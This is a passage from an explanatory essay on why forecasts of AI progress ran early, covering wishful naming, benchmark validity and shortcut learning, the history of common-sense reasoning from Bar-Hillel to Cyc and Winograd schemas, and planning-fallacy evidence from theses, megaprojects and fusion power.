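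McDermott admitted making these mistakes himself, and expected people in other fields to have "equally bad faults". If so, bad habits alone cannot explain why AI's forecasts missed by so much more than those of other computing fields. But wishful names probably do more harm where nobody can check them. An engineer who labels a part BRAKE soon finds out whether it stops the car, but a researcher who labels a loop UNDERSTAND has no agreed way to test it, because there is no scientific account of understanding.

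### Tests that promise too much

Names like UNDERSTAND are less of a problem inside today's AI systems. GPT-3, for example, consists mainly of about 175 billion numbers that nobody chose or named individually. Wishful names now appear mostly in benchmark titles and in what people say about AI systems.

Mitchell gives "machine learning" as an example. A person who has learned something can usually apply it in a new setting, but in 2021 machines often could not, and researchers in a subfield called transfer learning were working on the problem. She also quotes an IBM executive saying that Watson could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds, and the lead researcher on DeepMind's Go program describing when the program "thought" it would win. Both presumably knew they were using shorthand, but Mitchell argues that shorthand misleads the public and can unconsciously affect experts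 too.

Mitchell's benchmark examples include the RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset and the General Language Understanding Evaluation. By 2021 the best machines had outscored people on both, and one headline announced that computers were "getting better than humans at reading". She objected that these benchmarks test only very limited versions of the abilities in their names. Scores can also depend on details unrelated to those abilities. Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* describes a study of 11 language models in which changing the order of the answers to multiple-choice questions could affect performance.

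Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures the general ability it is meant to measure. A reading test can be valid in this sense for people but not for machines. People who correctly answer questions about a passage can generally also summarise it or notice contradictions in it, because they use the same ability for all three tasks. A machine may answer the questions using a method that is no use for anything else.

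The headline about reading was premature, but perhaps not by long. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for reading and writing on their list of abilities. Someone who took the benchmark names of 2021 literally would have been wrong by a few years, while Simon was wrong by more than four decades.

### The right answer for the wrong reason

In shortcut learning, a machine learns a pattern in its training data that gives correct answers without the ability its trainers had in mind. The Yale Review essay describes a neural network that was highly accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones in photographs, but was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler. Rulers often appeared in the training pictures of malignant lesions but not in those of benign ones, and the trainers did not notice this at first.

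A made-up example shows how much a shortcut can raise a score. Suppose a test has pictures of 50 malignant and 50 benign lesions, with rulers in 40 of the malignant pictures and 5 of the benign ones. A program that labels a lesion malignant only when there is a ruler in the picture gets 40 + 45 = 85 out of 100. If a clinic photographs the same lesions without rulers, the program labels them all benign and gets 50. Testing on more pictures from the original collection would not have revealed the problem, because rulers would again have appeared mostly in the malignant ones.

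Psychologists know this problem from Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that tapped out the answers to arithmetic problems with his hoof. An official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. He could answer even when his trainer was away, which ruled out signals from the trainer. Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found the explanation in 1907. Hans failed when his questioners did not know the answer, and also when he could not see their faces. He was using tiny changes in their expressions to know when to stop tapping, and Pfungst could not suppress his own even when he tried.

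Mitchell's group tested whether o3 and two other reasoning models used shortcuts to solve simple versions of Chollet's grid puzzles. Each puzzle was based on one concept, such as "inside" and "outside", and the group asked for the rule as well as the answer. When the models answered correctly, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people.

However, the same study found that scores sometimes understated the models' ability to reason. When the models received the puzzles as images, they sometimes stated the right rule but got the answer wrong because they had misjudged the size of the grid. A benchmark score can therefore mislead a forecaster in either direction, although the benchmark's name usually encourages only overestimates.

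Shortcuts are also less of a worry for some achievements. If a model proves a theorem that nobody had proved before, it cannot have memorised the proof, and the proof is correct however the model found it, though it remains uncertain what else the model can do.

### Do names cause bad forecasts?

Wishful names are common. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that terms attributing human traits to language models were widespread and becoming more so. But models also became much more capable in those years, so some of the new language may have been more accurate.

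The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues object to calling the text a model produces before its answer "thoughts" or "reasoning traces". According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), they make the stronger claim that such terms have led even experts to overestimate AI systems and pursue questionable lines of research. This comes close to supporting Mitchell's explanation, but experts can overestimate a system without predicting too early a date for future advances.

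Nobody seems to have measured whether names change researchers' forecasts. One could test this fairly easily by giving researchers the same results from the same system, telling half of them that it "understands" stories and the other half that it "maps text to stored patterns", and asking them all when they expect human-level AI. Earlier work cited in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) found that the metaphors people use to describe an AI system can shape what its users expect of it. A similar effect on researchers is plausible, though they know far more about these systems than ordinary users do.

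Without such an experiment, it is hard to tell whether grand names cause optimism or result from it. A researcher who already expects machines to understand English within ten years will naturally call his loop UNDERSTAND. Simon's case suggests that researchers can be overoptimistic without a grand name. According to The Yale Review, McCarthy wanted to call the field "artificial intelligence", while Simon and Newell argued for "complex information processing". Simon preferred the duller name and still made some of the boldest forecasts. But he did not avoid grand words altogether, since he was also willing to say that machines already thought.

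Unflattering names can mislead too. Critics dismissed early language models as "stochastic parrots" and "autocomplete on steroids". Anyone who forecast the models' progress from those phrases would have been far too pessimistic. If names do affect forecasts, they bias them toward optimism only when enthusiasts choose the names.

### From one answer to the next

There is better evidence on the related question of how people who see a model succeed at one task judge its chances at another. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples from online participants. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two widely used benchmarks and ranged from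 law to tracking the positions of players in a soccer match.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates. Seeing a model answer a question about a television comedy, for instance, did not change how well they expected it to do arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and concentrated on those. They also used BERT to estimate how people would react to other pairs, and it gave a 46% chance that people would revise an estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. If that is correct, ordinary people react more readily to a failure than to a success, which is not what we would expect if the first-step fallacy were a universal habit.

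People still often misjudged what a model could do. After Meta's Llama-2 (70B) correctly answered a question about saving and disposable income, people became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it then got a sum wrong. It also tracked the soccer players correctly in one problem and failed on an almost identical one.

To compare models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations matched what each model could do. Let $b$ be the probability that a person gives to a correct answer, and let $y$ be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Each question contributes

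$$yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b),$$

and the total is divided by the highest total possible. The number $\alpha$ sets how much misplaced confidence counts. Suppose a model gets one question right, when people gave it an 80% chance, and another wrong, when they gave it 60%. With $\alpha = 1$ the score is $(0.8 + 0.4)/2 = 0.6$. With $\alpha = 99$, which suits someone who will use the model only if they are at least 99% sure of it, the score is $(0.8 + 99 \times 0.4)/100$, or about 0.40.

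| Model | Score when both errors count equally ($\alpha = 1$) | Score when misplaced confidence counts 99 times as much ($\alpha = 99$) |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of eight models in the first column and the worst in the second. The researchers concluded that larger models can induce false confidence. The differences in the second column are tiny, though, and the scores use only BERT's estimates of people's beliefs. More strikingly, all the scores in that column are below 0.4, which means that people were on average about 60% confident on questions that the models got wrong. Since most pairs of questions changed nobody's mind, people probably had much of that confidence before they saw any answer.

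Biswas and colleagues measured how people's confidence in an AI carried over from one task to another. Over 7,200 trials, 240 participants used a simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. The AI's accuracy was fixed within each task. Participants who finished one task with 10 points more confidence in the AI started the next with 3 to 4 points more. Within a task, they adjusted their confidence in the right direction, but only about half as much as the evidence justified.

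The experimenters expected rational users to start afresh with each task. That seems too strict, since language models that are better at one task are often better at others, so carrying over a third of one's confidence might be sensible. The slow updating is clearer evidence of a mistake. It would make people too optimistic about a system that starts well and then disappoints, and too pessimistic about one that keeps exceeding expectations.

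People may make these errors because they imagine the machine as a person. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux in which participants wrongly assumed that human ideas of difficulty applied to a language model. None of these experiments shows that names cause the errors. Vafa's participants did not know which model they were judging, so people can overestimate a machine without being influenced by a flattering name. The experiments also tested the public's judgments of what current systems could do, not researchers' predictions of when future ones would arrive.

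### What counts as understanding

To apply McDermott's test, people have to judge whether G0034 implements some part of understanding, but they can't do that until they agree on what understanding is. In a 2023 review of the debate about language models, Mitchell and the complexity scientist David Krakauer suggested that there may be several kinds of understanding, with different strengths and limits, so a machine could have one kind and lack another.

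Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, believes that predicting the next word well enough requires understanding the world. To predict how a detective story names the murderer, for example, a model would need to keep track of who was where and why. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. Sutskever has also criticized the models, saying in 2025 that they "generalize dramatically worse than people", as The Yale Review reports.

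Understanding can be defined as whatever supports the right range of performance, which avoids arguments about what goes on inside a machine. On this view, people and machines understand a story if they can explain it, answer unexpected questions about it and say what would have happened if a character had stayed at home. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises a similar argument about general intelligence. Its proponents point out that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than language models have already provided.

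That comparison is fairer to machines than it looks. A few good answers are strong evidence about a person's abilities because we know from long experience what else people who give such answers can do. We had no such experience with language models. But we need it less as a machine performs more kinds of tasks, because we can see that it can do them and don't have to infer it.

Clever Hans gave right answers without understanding arithmetic, but his case doesn't refute the performance view, because Pfungst exposed him by testing his performance in more situations. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, and a horse that could do sums would have passed. The two sides disagree less about Hans than about whether a machine that passed every such test would still lack anything. A forecaster can leave that question open, because the date they predict depends on whether success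 on the tests carries over to the remaining work.

### Mitchell's six principles

Mitchell thinks that AI researchers should borrow their methods from people who study babies and animals, which also cannot simply explain how they think. She set out six principles in a lecture in December 2025 and published them in AI Magazine in 2026:

- Watch for your own tendency to see human traits in other things. A monkey that seems to be smiling is terrified.
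- Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and run control experiments to rule out other explanations, as Pfungst did.
- Vary the test. GPT-3 matched or beat people on some analogy problems, but GPT models did much worse when the researchers changed the order of the alphabet, while people did about as well as before.
- Ask how the system gets its answers.
- Separate competence from performance. A baby who doesn't search for a hidden toy may know that it still exists but be unable to plan the search.
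- Study the failures, and publish results that disappoint.

Researchers following these principles would have caught the ruler in the pictures of skin lesions, and most of the principles are hard to argue with, but they take a long time to apply. In 2007 psychologists reported that babies preferred a puppet that helped another puppet up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012 a second group suggested that the babies just liked seeing the puppet bounce at the top. The original group's lead author disputed this in 2015, and in 2024 a study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Psychologists could spend seventeen years on this question because babies stay much the same, but AI companies replace their models every few months, so by the time a model has been carefully tested, hardly anybody may still be using it.

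Better measurement would solve only part of a forecaster's problem. It can show how far a machine is from an ability, but predicting when machines will have that ability also requires estimating how quickly researchers will close the gap. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 measured the gap carefully, much as Mitchell recommends, and were still too pessimistic about how soon machines would close it.

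## Common sense: the obstacle that was noticed late

Researchers can't measure how far machines are from an ability that nobody has noticed. The best historical example is common sense, which people use without noticing. It consists of everyday knowledge of things, people and causes, and the ability to apply that knowledge. Because it feels effortless, people easily leave it out of an estimate, and many AI programs later failed for lack of it. But two researchers had described the problem in print by 1960, so unawareness of it can't by itself explain the field's optimism.

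### The box in the pen

Researchers in machine translation met the problem early. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, considered how a computer would translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a boy who is happy to find the toy box he has been looking for. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or a playpen, and other languages may use a different word for each. Any reader immediately understands that the box was in the playpen.

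To choose the playpen meaning for a reason rather than by chance, a translator has to know that a toy box is larger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen, and that a thing can't be inside something smaller than itself. The dictionaries and grammars of translation programs didn't contain such facts. Data on which words tend to occur together is not enough either. A program that links "pen" with "inkstand" will translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly, but will wrongly choose the writing tool for "The inkstand was in the pen".

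The mathematician Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum did much to start research on machine translation, had suggested that one could determine a word's meaning from enough of the surrounding words. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers, but that a computer storing the whole book would still have no information about the size of a playpen.

When Bar-Hillel put this to colleagues, they first asked why they couldn't give the machine the knowledge as well. He thought this would take a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical". Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them all, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw the same inferences in the same circumstances.

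Bar-Hillel also explained why translation programs looked closer to success than they were. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible combinations of English words. If there are 30,000, a program that settles all but four of the words, and leaves three options for each of those, reduces the total to $3^4 = 81$, eliminating 99.7% of the combinations. But choosing the right options for those four words may require knowledge of the world, and the program has made no progress on that problem.

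### The 1966 verdict on machine translation

American funding for machine translation dried up after ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966). ALPAC was a committee that advised three government agencies. Its chairman was John Pierce, who had asked McCarthy and Minsky how long he would have to wait. The report found that no machine had translated general scientific text without human help, and that none was about to. In 1962, after eight years of work, a project at Georgetown University still needed people to correct its output, and the corrected translation took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translation.

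ALPAC printed four systems' translations of a Russian article on space biology. One system listed "onion/bow" among the plants, because the Russian word can mean either, and turned cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics". A reader knows that a bow is not a plant. The committee found these samples less readable than the output of a famous 1954 demonstration by Georgetown and IBM, which had used simple or selected sentences about topics such as crude oil and dynamite. The committee called such early results "deceptively encouraging".

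Victor Yngve, who worked on translation at MIT, had concluded by 1964 that the field had reached a "semantic barrier" and that machines would translate adequately only when they understood the text. His diagnosis was essentially the same as Bar-Hillel's, but Yngve wanted to continue the research.

However, ALPAC's verdict did not depend on that diagnosis. The committee thought much of the trouble came from unnatural constructions and word order, which are mostly matters of grammar. It also cited cost and lack of need, since the government had more translators available than work for them. One of its members, Oettinger (1963), had already blamed the hopes for machine translation on overzealous propagandists and the wishful thinking of potential users. The collapse therefore shows that researchers had badly underestimated the difficulties of translation, of which common sense was only one.

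### What McCarthy proposed and the experts left out

McCarthy had made common sense a goal of AI research before ALPAC existed. In a paper published in 1959, he proposed the "advice taker", a program that people could improve by telling it facts instead of rewriting it. He said a program has common sense if it automatically deduces "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" from what it is told and what it already knows. For example, if a man at his desk at home wants to go to the airport and his car is at home, the program should deduce that he should walk to the car and drive. Bar-Hillel, who heard McCarthy present the paper, said it belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas".

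Most of the difficulty lies in deciding what counts as "sufficiently wide". A program that deduces too little won't work out how the man can leave his desk, but one that deduces everything it can will never finish. McCarthy's definition gives no way to tell how much is enough or how long it would take to reach that point. McCarthy knew that a fully intelligent machine would need common sense. If Moravec remembered correctly, McCarthy was still overoptimistic enough in 1963 to hope to build one within ten years.

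By 1983 he was calling common sense the key problem facing AI, in a passage that *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) quotes at length. His evidence was the expert systems of the time, which often performed impressively in their own fields but were "brittle", by which he meant that they were hard to extend beyond what their designers had planned for and usually did not recognise their own limits.

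In a standard example, a program that diagnoses skin diseases may diagnose measles if a user describes a rusty car as having reddish spots. According to *Common Sense Reasoning*, a paper on the Cyc project, such programs lack general knowledge such as "Wet metal may rust" and "Inanimate objects don't get diseases". No dermatologist would think of mentioning these facts in an interview. The engineers asked specialists for what other people didn't know, so the programs contained specialist knowledge without the ordinary knowledge people use to judge when it applies.

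This fits the limited-understanding explanation better than most of the evidence from the 1960s does. The missing knowledge was ordinary, and both the specialists and the engineers had it, but they left it out because neither group noticed using it.

### Writing common sense down

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc (from "encyclopedia"), a project to enter common sense into a computer by hand. This was more or less what Bar-Hillel had called chimerical. In an interview for WIRED's *CYC-O* (1994), Lenat recalled noticing in about 1983 that almost every branch of AI was running into the same obstacle.

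The team started from encyclopedia articles and wrote down what the writers assumed readers already knew. Another exercise used two sentences that McCarthy had suggested: Napoleon died on St Helena, and Wellington was saddened. A reader infers that Wellington was still alive and had heard the news. To draw the same inference, a program needs the facts that people live for one continuous stretch of time, that they react only to events they know about, and that news of famous people travels. As Lenat and colleagues point out, nobody would expect Wellington to have heard if Napoleon's barber had died.

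Their 1985 plan is unusually explicit about its assumptions. A one-volume encyclopedia has about 30,000 articles, most of them a paragraph long. If one person can encode a paragraph a day, the work takes about 150 person-years, and the team expected to finish in roughly a decade. The uncertain part was how much common-sense knowledge the articles would require. Each new article initially needed dozens of new common-sense entries, and the team guessed that this would fall to about 0.1 entries per article after the first few thousand articles.

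The total number of new entries depended almost entirely on that guess. If every article needed 24, the encyclopedia's 30,000 articles would need 720,000. If the rate fell to 0.1 per article after the first 3,000, they would need about 75,000. The team had no theory of common sense from which to calculate the rate, and they said that if it didn't fall, that would itself be an interesting finding.

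Lenat delivered most of the manual work he promised. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) reported that a person-century of effort had produced about a million hand-written statements, such as that you have to be awake to eat and that you can't remember events that haven't happened yet. He had thought that number would be enough for Cyc to start learning by reading, from the mid-1990s. But in 1991 he had put the necessary number at about 10 million. In 1995 he still had "very high" hopes for machine learning and language understanding over the next ten years.

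*Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025) concludes that Cyc failed. The project eventually contained about 30 million statements and took about 2,000 person-years and $200 million, but the breakthrough that Lenat repeatedly predicted never came. Cyc had some commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how it flagged a possible case of insider dealing. An organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc inferred that they knew each other.

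Lenat's Cyc team predicted fairly well how fast people could write statements down, which Armstrong and Sotala call grind, but they were badly wrong about how many statements would be enough and what would happen when they had them. With a theory of common sense, they might have known. However, Lenat wrote in 1995 that he had started out "knowing we had little chance of success", so the early plan may not show what he expected. His later predictions are harder to excuse this way.

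### The trophy and the suitcase

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense that he hoped nobody could pass by tricks. He named it the Winograd Schema Challenge, after an example from Terry Winograd's thesis. Each schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, and the change alters what a pronoun refers to. The best-known pair begins with "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large". Here "it" refers to the trophy, but if "small" replaces "large", "it" refers to the suitcase.

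The pairing was meant to prevent shortcuts. A program that always chooses the nearer noun will get only one sentence of each pair right, so it will average 50% if the testers pick one sentence at random from each pair. The rules also excluded sentences that a program could solve from word associations, such as one about a racecar passing a school bus because "it" was going fast. "Racecar" and "fast" often occur together. People get about 95% right, and Levesque expected that a machine would need common sense to do as well.

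*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports the results that followed. At the only competition, in 2016, six programs tried 60 related pronoun problems, and the best got 58% right. In May 2019 a system reached 72.5% on the main collection of schemas, and in November another reached 90.1%. Both were language models trained on large amounts of text and then on similar pronoun problems.

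The collection had flaws. Word associations alone could solve 37 of its 273 sentences, such as one about a tree that crashes through a roof, where "repaired" goes with roofs and not with trees. Researchers also usually scored each sentence separately instead of scoring the pairs. A system that gets 90% of the sentences right may get only 80% of the pairs right, because one mistake makes the whole pair wrong. When another group made the scoring, training and test format stricter, the models' results dropped significantly.

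Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the challenge's designers, concluded that it was a poor test of common sense. They had assumed that because people use common sense to work out the pronoun, machines would have to as well. But their criticism applies best to models trained specifically on pronoun problems. They acknowledge that the tightened tests did not cover newer models without such training, which are the models most people use today.

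### Melting ice and impossible videos

By 2025 researchers were testing common sense with stranger situations. SimpleBench, for example, is a collection of trick questions about everyday life. In one, someone puts ice cubes into a pan where an egg is frying, and the test-taker must say how many whole cubes are in the pan a few minutes later. The answer is none, because the ice has melted, but the numbers in the question make it look like an arithmetic problem. A small group of people averaged about 84% on the collection. The best model's score rose from about 42% in autumn 2024 to about 76% in November 2025.

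Models did much worse at judging physical events by sight. In June 2025 researchers at Meta published IntPhys 2, a test in which a system must tell physically possible videos from impossible ones, such as one where an object disappears behind a screen and never comes out. People scored almost perfectly, while most models did about as well as chance. The result is weak evidence about models at the end of 2026, given how quickly scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose that year. Still, it fits the slow progress of household robots and a remark by Kocijan and colleagues that AI is more likely to go wrong about a pot falling off a counter than about whether machines can be conscious.

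### A name for whatever is missing

Programs kept failing for want of common sense, and researchers did not know how much of it a machine would need or how to supply it. Lenat's memory of 1983 and the first reaction of Bar-Hillel's colleagues, who treated knowledge of the world as one more component to add, suggest that researchers were overoptimistic because they had no concept of common sense. But McCarthy had the concept in 1959, and anyone working on translation could read Bar-Hillel's paper.

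A more damaging objection is that "common sense" is only a name for whatever machines can't do yet. If so, saying that programs failed because they lacked common sense means only that they failed because they lacked something. The history of Winograd schemas gives this objection some support. The designers treated working out what "it" refers to as a matter of common sense until machines could do it, and then decided that it had not required common sense. In 2012 a colleague asked them whether they would be convinced of a system's intelligence if it passed their test and nothing else, and by 2022 they plainly were not convinced.

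In their defence, several researchers had warned that this would happen. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter, who had supervised Mitchell's doctorate in the 1980s, wrote to Ernest Davis, one of the designers, that engineers would find clever brute-force techniques for the schemas "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". So the verdict of 2022 was not simply an excuse made up after machines had passed.

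The term "common sense" explains something when the person using it says beforehand what knowledge a program lacks and what it will get wrong as a result. Bar-Hillel did this by naming the missing knowledge (the relative sizes of boxes and pens) and the sentences that would cause trouble. Kocijan and colleagues partly did so too, suggesting that better tests might ask a system to answer free-form questions about a long document or carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Language models now do both routinely, at least for tasks on a computer. When Lenat died in 2023, Marcus wrote in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023* that the work of getting machines to reason about common sense still lay ahead. Anyone who says the same today needs to specify which tasks they mean.

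Identifying a specific obstacle does not show when it will be overcome. Bar-Hillel was right about why the programs of 1960 would fail, but he also thought that no imaginable program could choose the right meaning of "pen". He was quite certain that fully automatic translation would "never" approach the quality of qualified human translators (Bar-Hillel, 1962). Language models now translate his "pen" sentence without difficulty.

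### Common sense without a theory

Lenat argued for entering common sense by hand because a system learns new things by relating them to what it already knows, so it can't learn much until it knows a lot. He also didn't think it could get the first million facts from text, because writers leave out whatever they expect readers to know. He used Bar-Hillel's example of the ambiguous word "pen" and wrote that statistics and word frequencies do not resolve such ambiguities.

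He was right that hardly anyone writes down that people have to be awake to eat. But people in stories generally wake up before they have breakfast, and they pack small things into larger ones. A model trained to predict such text can learn many of these regularities even if no sentence states them. Researchers trained language models this way without first developing a theory of common sense or listing what it contains.

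So people could build machines with much common sense without having a theory of it. This counts against the idea that AI was slow because nobody understood common sense, although a good theory might have led to the same result sooner. Forecasters may still have needed a theory to predict progress, though. Lenat's estimates of how many facts would be enough changed, as we would expect if he had no way to calculate the number.

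But a theory of common sense alone would probably not have produced accurate timelines either. Suppose somebody in 1985 had worked out exactly how many everyday facts an adult knows. Lenat could have used the number to estimate how long it would take to type them in, but the estimate would have been irrelevant to machines that learned such facts from text. Forecasters needed to know both what was missing and which methods would work.

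Yngve came close to admitting this in his letter to ALPAC. He was convinced that fully automatic translation would be feasible one day, but he thought it required basic knowledge that nobody had, and he sensibly said it was "anybody's guess" how soon anyone would get it. Machines now translate well, as he expected, though the people who built them never had to write down how a translator understands a sentence.

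## Planning, money and publicity: causes of optimism found in every field

People who write theses or build railways also underestimate how long their work will take, and a theory of intelligence would not correct their estimates. They commit the planning fallacy, expecting their own project to go faster than similar ones have. People who need money or attention also have a reason to promise more than they believe they can deliver. If these causes produce errors as large as those in AI research, limited understanding of intelligence explains little of the field's overoptimism.

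### Students who finished late

The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, blamed the planning fallacy on an "internal" approach to forecasting. A planner who takes it thinks through the parts of the project at hand and the difficulties each might bring. An "external" approach leaves these details aside and asks how long such projects usually last. The internal approach tends to produce early dates because a plan works only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose that ten different setbacks could delay a building, and that each has an independent 10% chance of happening. A planner can reasonably dismiss any one of them, but the probability of at least one is

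$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65.$$

Kahneman and Tversky noted that people often underestimate how long projects will take, even when underestimating hurts them. Adding a margin for delays rarely corrects the error, because people make the margin too small. Checking how long similar projects usually take doesn't always work either, because some problems have no useful precedents. Their example was predicting when an effective cure for leukaemia would be found. Human-level AI was a similar problem in 1960, when Simon could not have looked up how long such machines usually take to build.

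Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their honours theses, which were nearly finished. On average the students expected to need 33.9 days, and those who finished took 55.5. Fewer than 30% met their best estimate. The students also predicted when they would hand in their theses if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half met that date. Students who expected to take longer generally did, so the estimates still contained some information.

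In a second study, students were on average 74% certain that they would finish a piece of academic work by the date they gave, but only 37% did, so they were overconfident as well as overoptimistic. Buehler and colleagues told some of them beforehand that the study would check their accuracy. This made no difference, which suggests that they were not just trying to look good. However, a reader's comment on the LessWrong article *Planning Fallacy*, quoting Wikipedia, mentions an experiment in which people who made their predictions anonymously showed no optimistic bias.

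When students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a task, 71% of their thoughts were about their plans, 3% about problems that might arise and 7% about past experience. Remembering earlier delays did not help by itself. The optimistic bias disappeared only when experimenters made students work out how their past experience applied to the present task, and even then the typical error was no smaller. Observers who predicted when somebody else would finish overestimated the time. A computer assignment took 6.8 days on average, while the students doing it had predicted 5.5 days and the observers 8.5.

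### Buildings, spacecraft and power stations

Bent Flyvbjerg, an economic geographer at Oxford, studies why large projects go over budget. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (2024) uses Oxford's database to compare cost overruns, after inflation, for 25 types of project, including these:

| Type of project | Number of projects | Average cost overrun | On or under budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear waste storage | 23 | 238% | 9% |
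| Olympic Games | 23 | 159% | 0% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 3% |
| Information technology | 5,403 | 73% | 59% |
| Aerospace | 97 | 60% | 9% |
| Buildings | 310 | 52% | 29% |
| Roads | 2,250 | 16% | 42% |
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 61% |

Settled science doesn't prevent overoptimism. Engineers have understood the physics of reactors and orbits for decades, yet nuclear power stations cost on average more than twice their budgets. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) calls the International Space Station's overrun of more than $5 billion typical of defence and aerospace. The Olympics require no new science, but every Games in the data went over budget. According to *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014), nine out of ten very large projects go over budget, and their overruns have not shrunk in 70 years.

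Solar power stations also rest on settled physics, but they cost almost exactly what their builders expected, probably because the builders get more practice. A solar farm consists of many identical panels, whereas each Olympic host is a beginner. The Oxford study recommends that hosts reuse and repeat the same components so that they can learn. People can evidently forecast well from experience, with or without a theory. Simon's generation had neither a theory of intelligence nor an earlier example of the machine they wanted to build, and the lack of examples may have mattered more when they predicted dates.

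Software is the closest thing to AI in the table. Most information technology projects kept to their budgets, but a minority went so far over that the average overrun was 73%. Early AI forecasts may have been similar, with many moderate errors by the researchers Michie surveyed and a few enormous ones by the leaders.

Cost overruns are an imperfect guide to delays, however. The Olympics open on schedule no matter how much they cost, because the date is fixed. Nearly 48% of the big projects in Flyvbjerg's data finished on budget, but only 8.5% finished both on budget and on time, according to the Next Big Idea Club's summary of his book with Dan Gardner.

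### Fusion power

Fusion power is a closer comparison to AI than an opera house is, because its researchers are also trying to build something that has never existed. A fusion plant would generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does. In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) collected 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 with estimates of how far off it was. On the curve they fitted, the expected wait for the first fusion electricity was 19.3 years in about 1993, which would have meant around 2012. The wait rose to 28.3 years in about 2003 and had fallen to 17.8 by the time of the study.

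These figures are rough because Takeda and colleagues counted jokes as forecasts. When a 2021 article repeated the line that a working reactor is "always just 30 years away", they recorded it as a forecast of 30 years. Takeda also works for a fusion start-up, as he told Gizmodo in *Why Is Fusion Energy Always 10 Years Away?*. In *Fusion power's future* (2022), the physicist Peter Turchi recalls a less encouraging pattern from his 60 years in the field. When the research programmes were 10 years old, a reactor was expected in another 10 years, and when they were 30 years old, it was expected in another 30.

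Fusion researchers were also too optimistic, although their work didn't require a theory of intelligence. But their science was incomplete too, because physicists in the 1950s knew how much energy fusion releases but not how to control the extremely hot gas in which it happens. Hackaday's *Fueling Up for Fusion* (2021) recounts that the early belief that fusion was only a few years away ended when the first designs, which squeezed the gas with the magnetic field of an electric current, proved unworkable. Fusion therefore supports a broader version of Mitchell's explanation, that people in any field forecast badly when nobody understands the main obstacle.

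### How far AI stands out

Few people have measured the accuracy of technology forecasts in general, but Richard Albright checked one set in 2002. The Year 2000, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright had eight experts judge the list, and they rated about 45% of the forecasts accurate. The successes included satellite broadcasts to homes and widespread business use of computers. The worst forecasts included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

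Muehlhauser (2016) argues in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that Kahn and Wiener probably expected 90 to 95% of their list to come true, which would make them hugely overconfident. Their wording is ambiguous, and nobody asked other experts about the same innovations at the time. A list of things that will happen by 2000 can also err only by being too optimistic, since an innovation that arrives in 1970 still counts as a success. Even so, the list shows that Simon and Minsky made their forecasts at a time when respected people had high expectations of technology in general.

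Dividing the actual time by the predicted time gives a rough comparison of the size of the errors. Buehler and colleagues give the dates for the three construction projects in the table. For fusion and human-level AI, the table uses the time to 2026, which is a minimum.

| Forecast | Time predicted | Time taken | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway to Canada's west coast (1871) | 10 years | 14 years | 1.4 |
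| Psychology theses | 33.9 days | 55.5 days | 1.6 |
| Sydney Opera House (1957) | 6 years | 16 years | 2.7 |
| Roof of Montreal's Olympic stadium (1969) | 7 years | 20 years | 2.9 |
| Fusion electricity (about 1993) | 19 years | At least 33 years | At least 1.7 |
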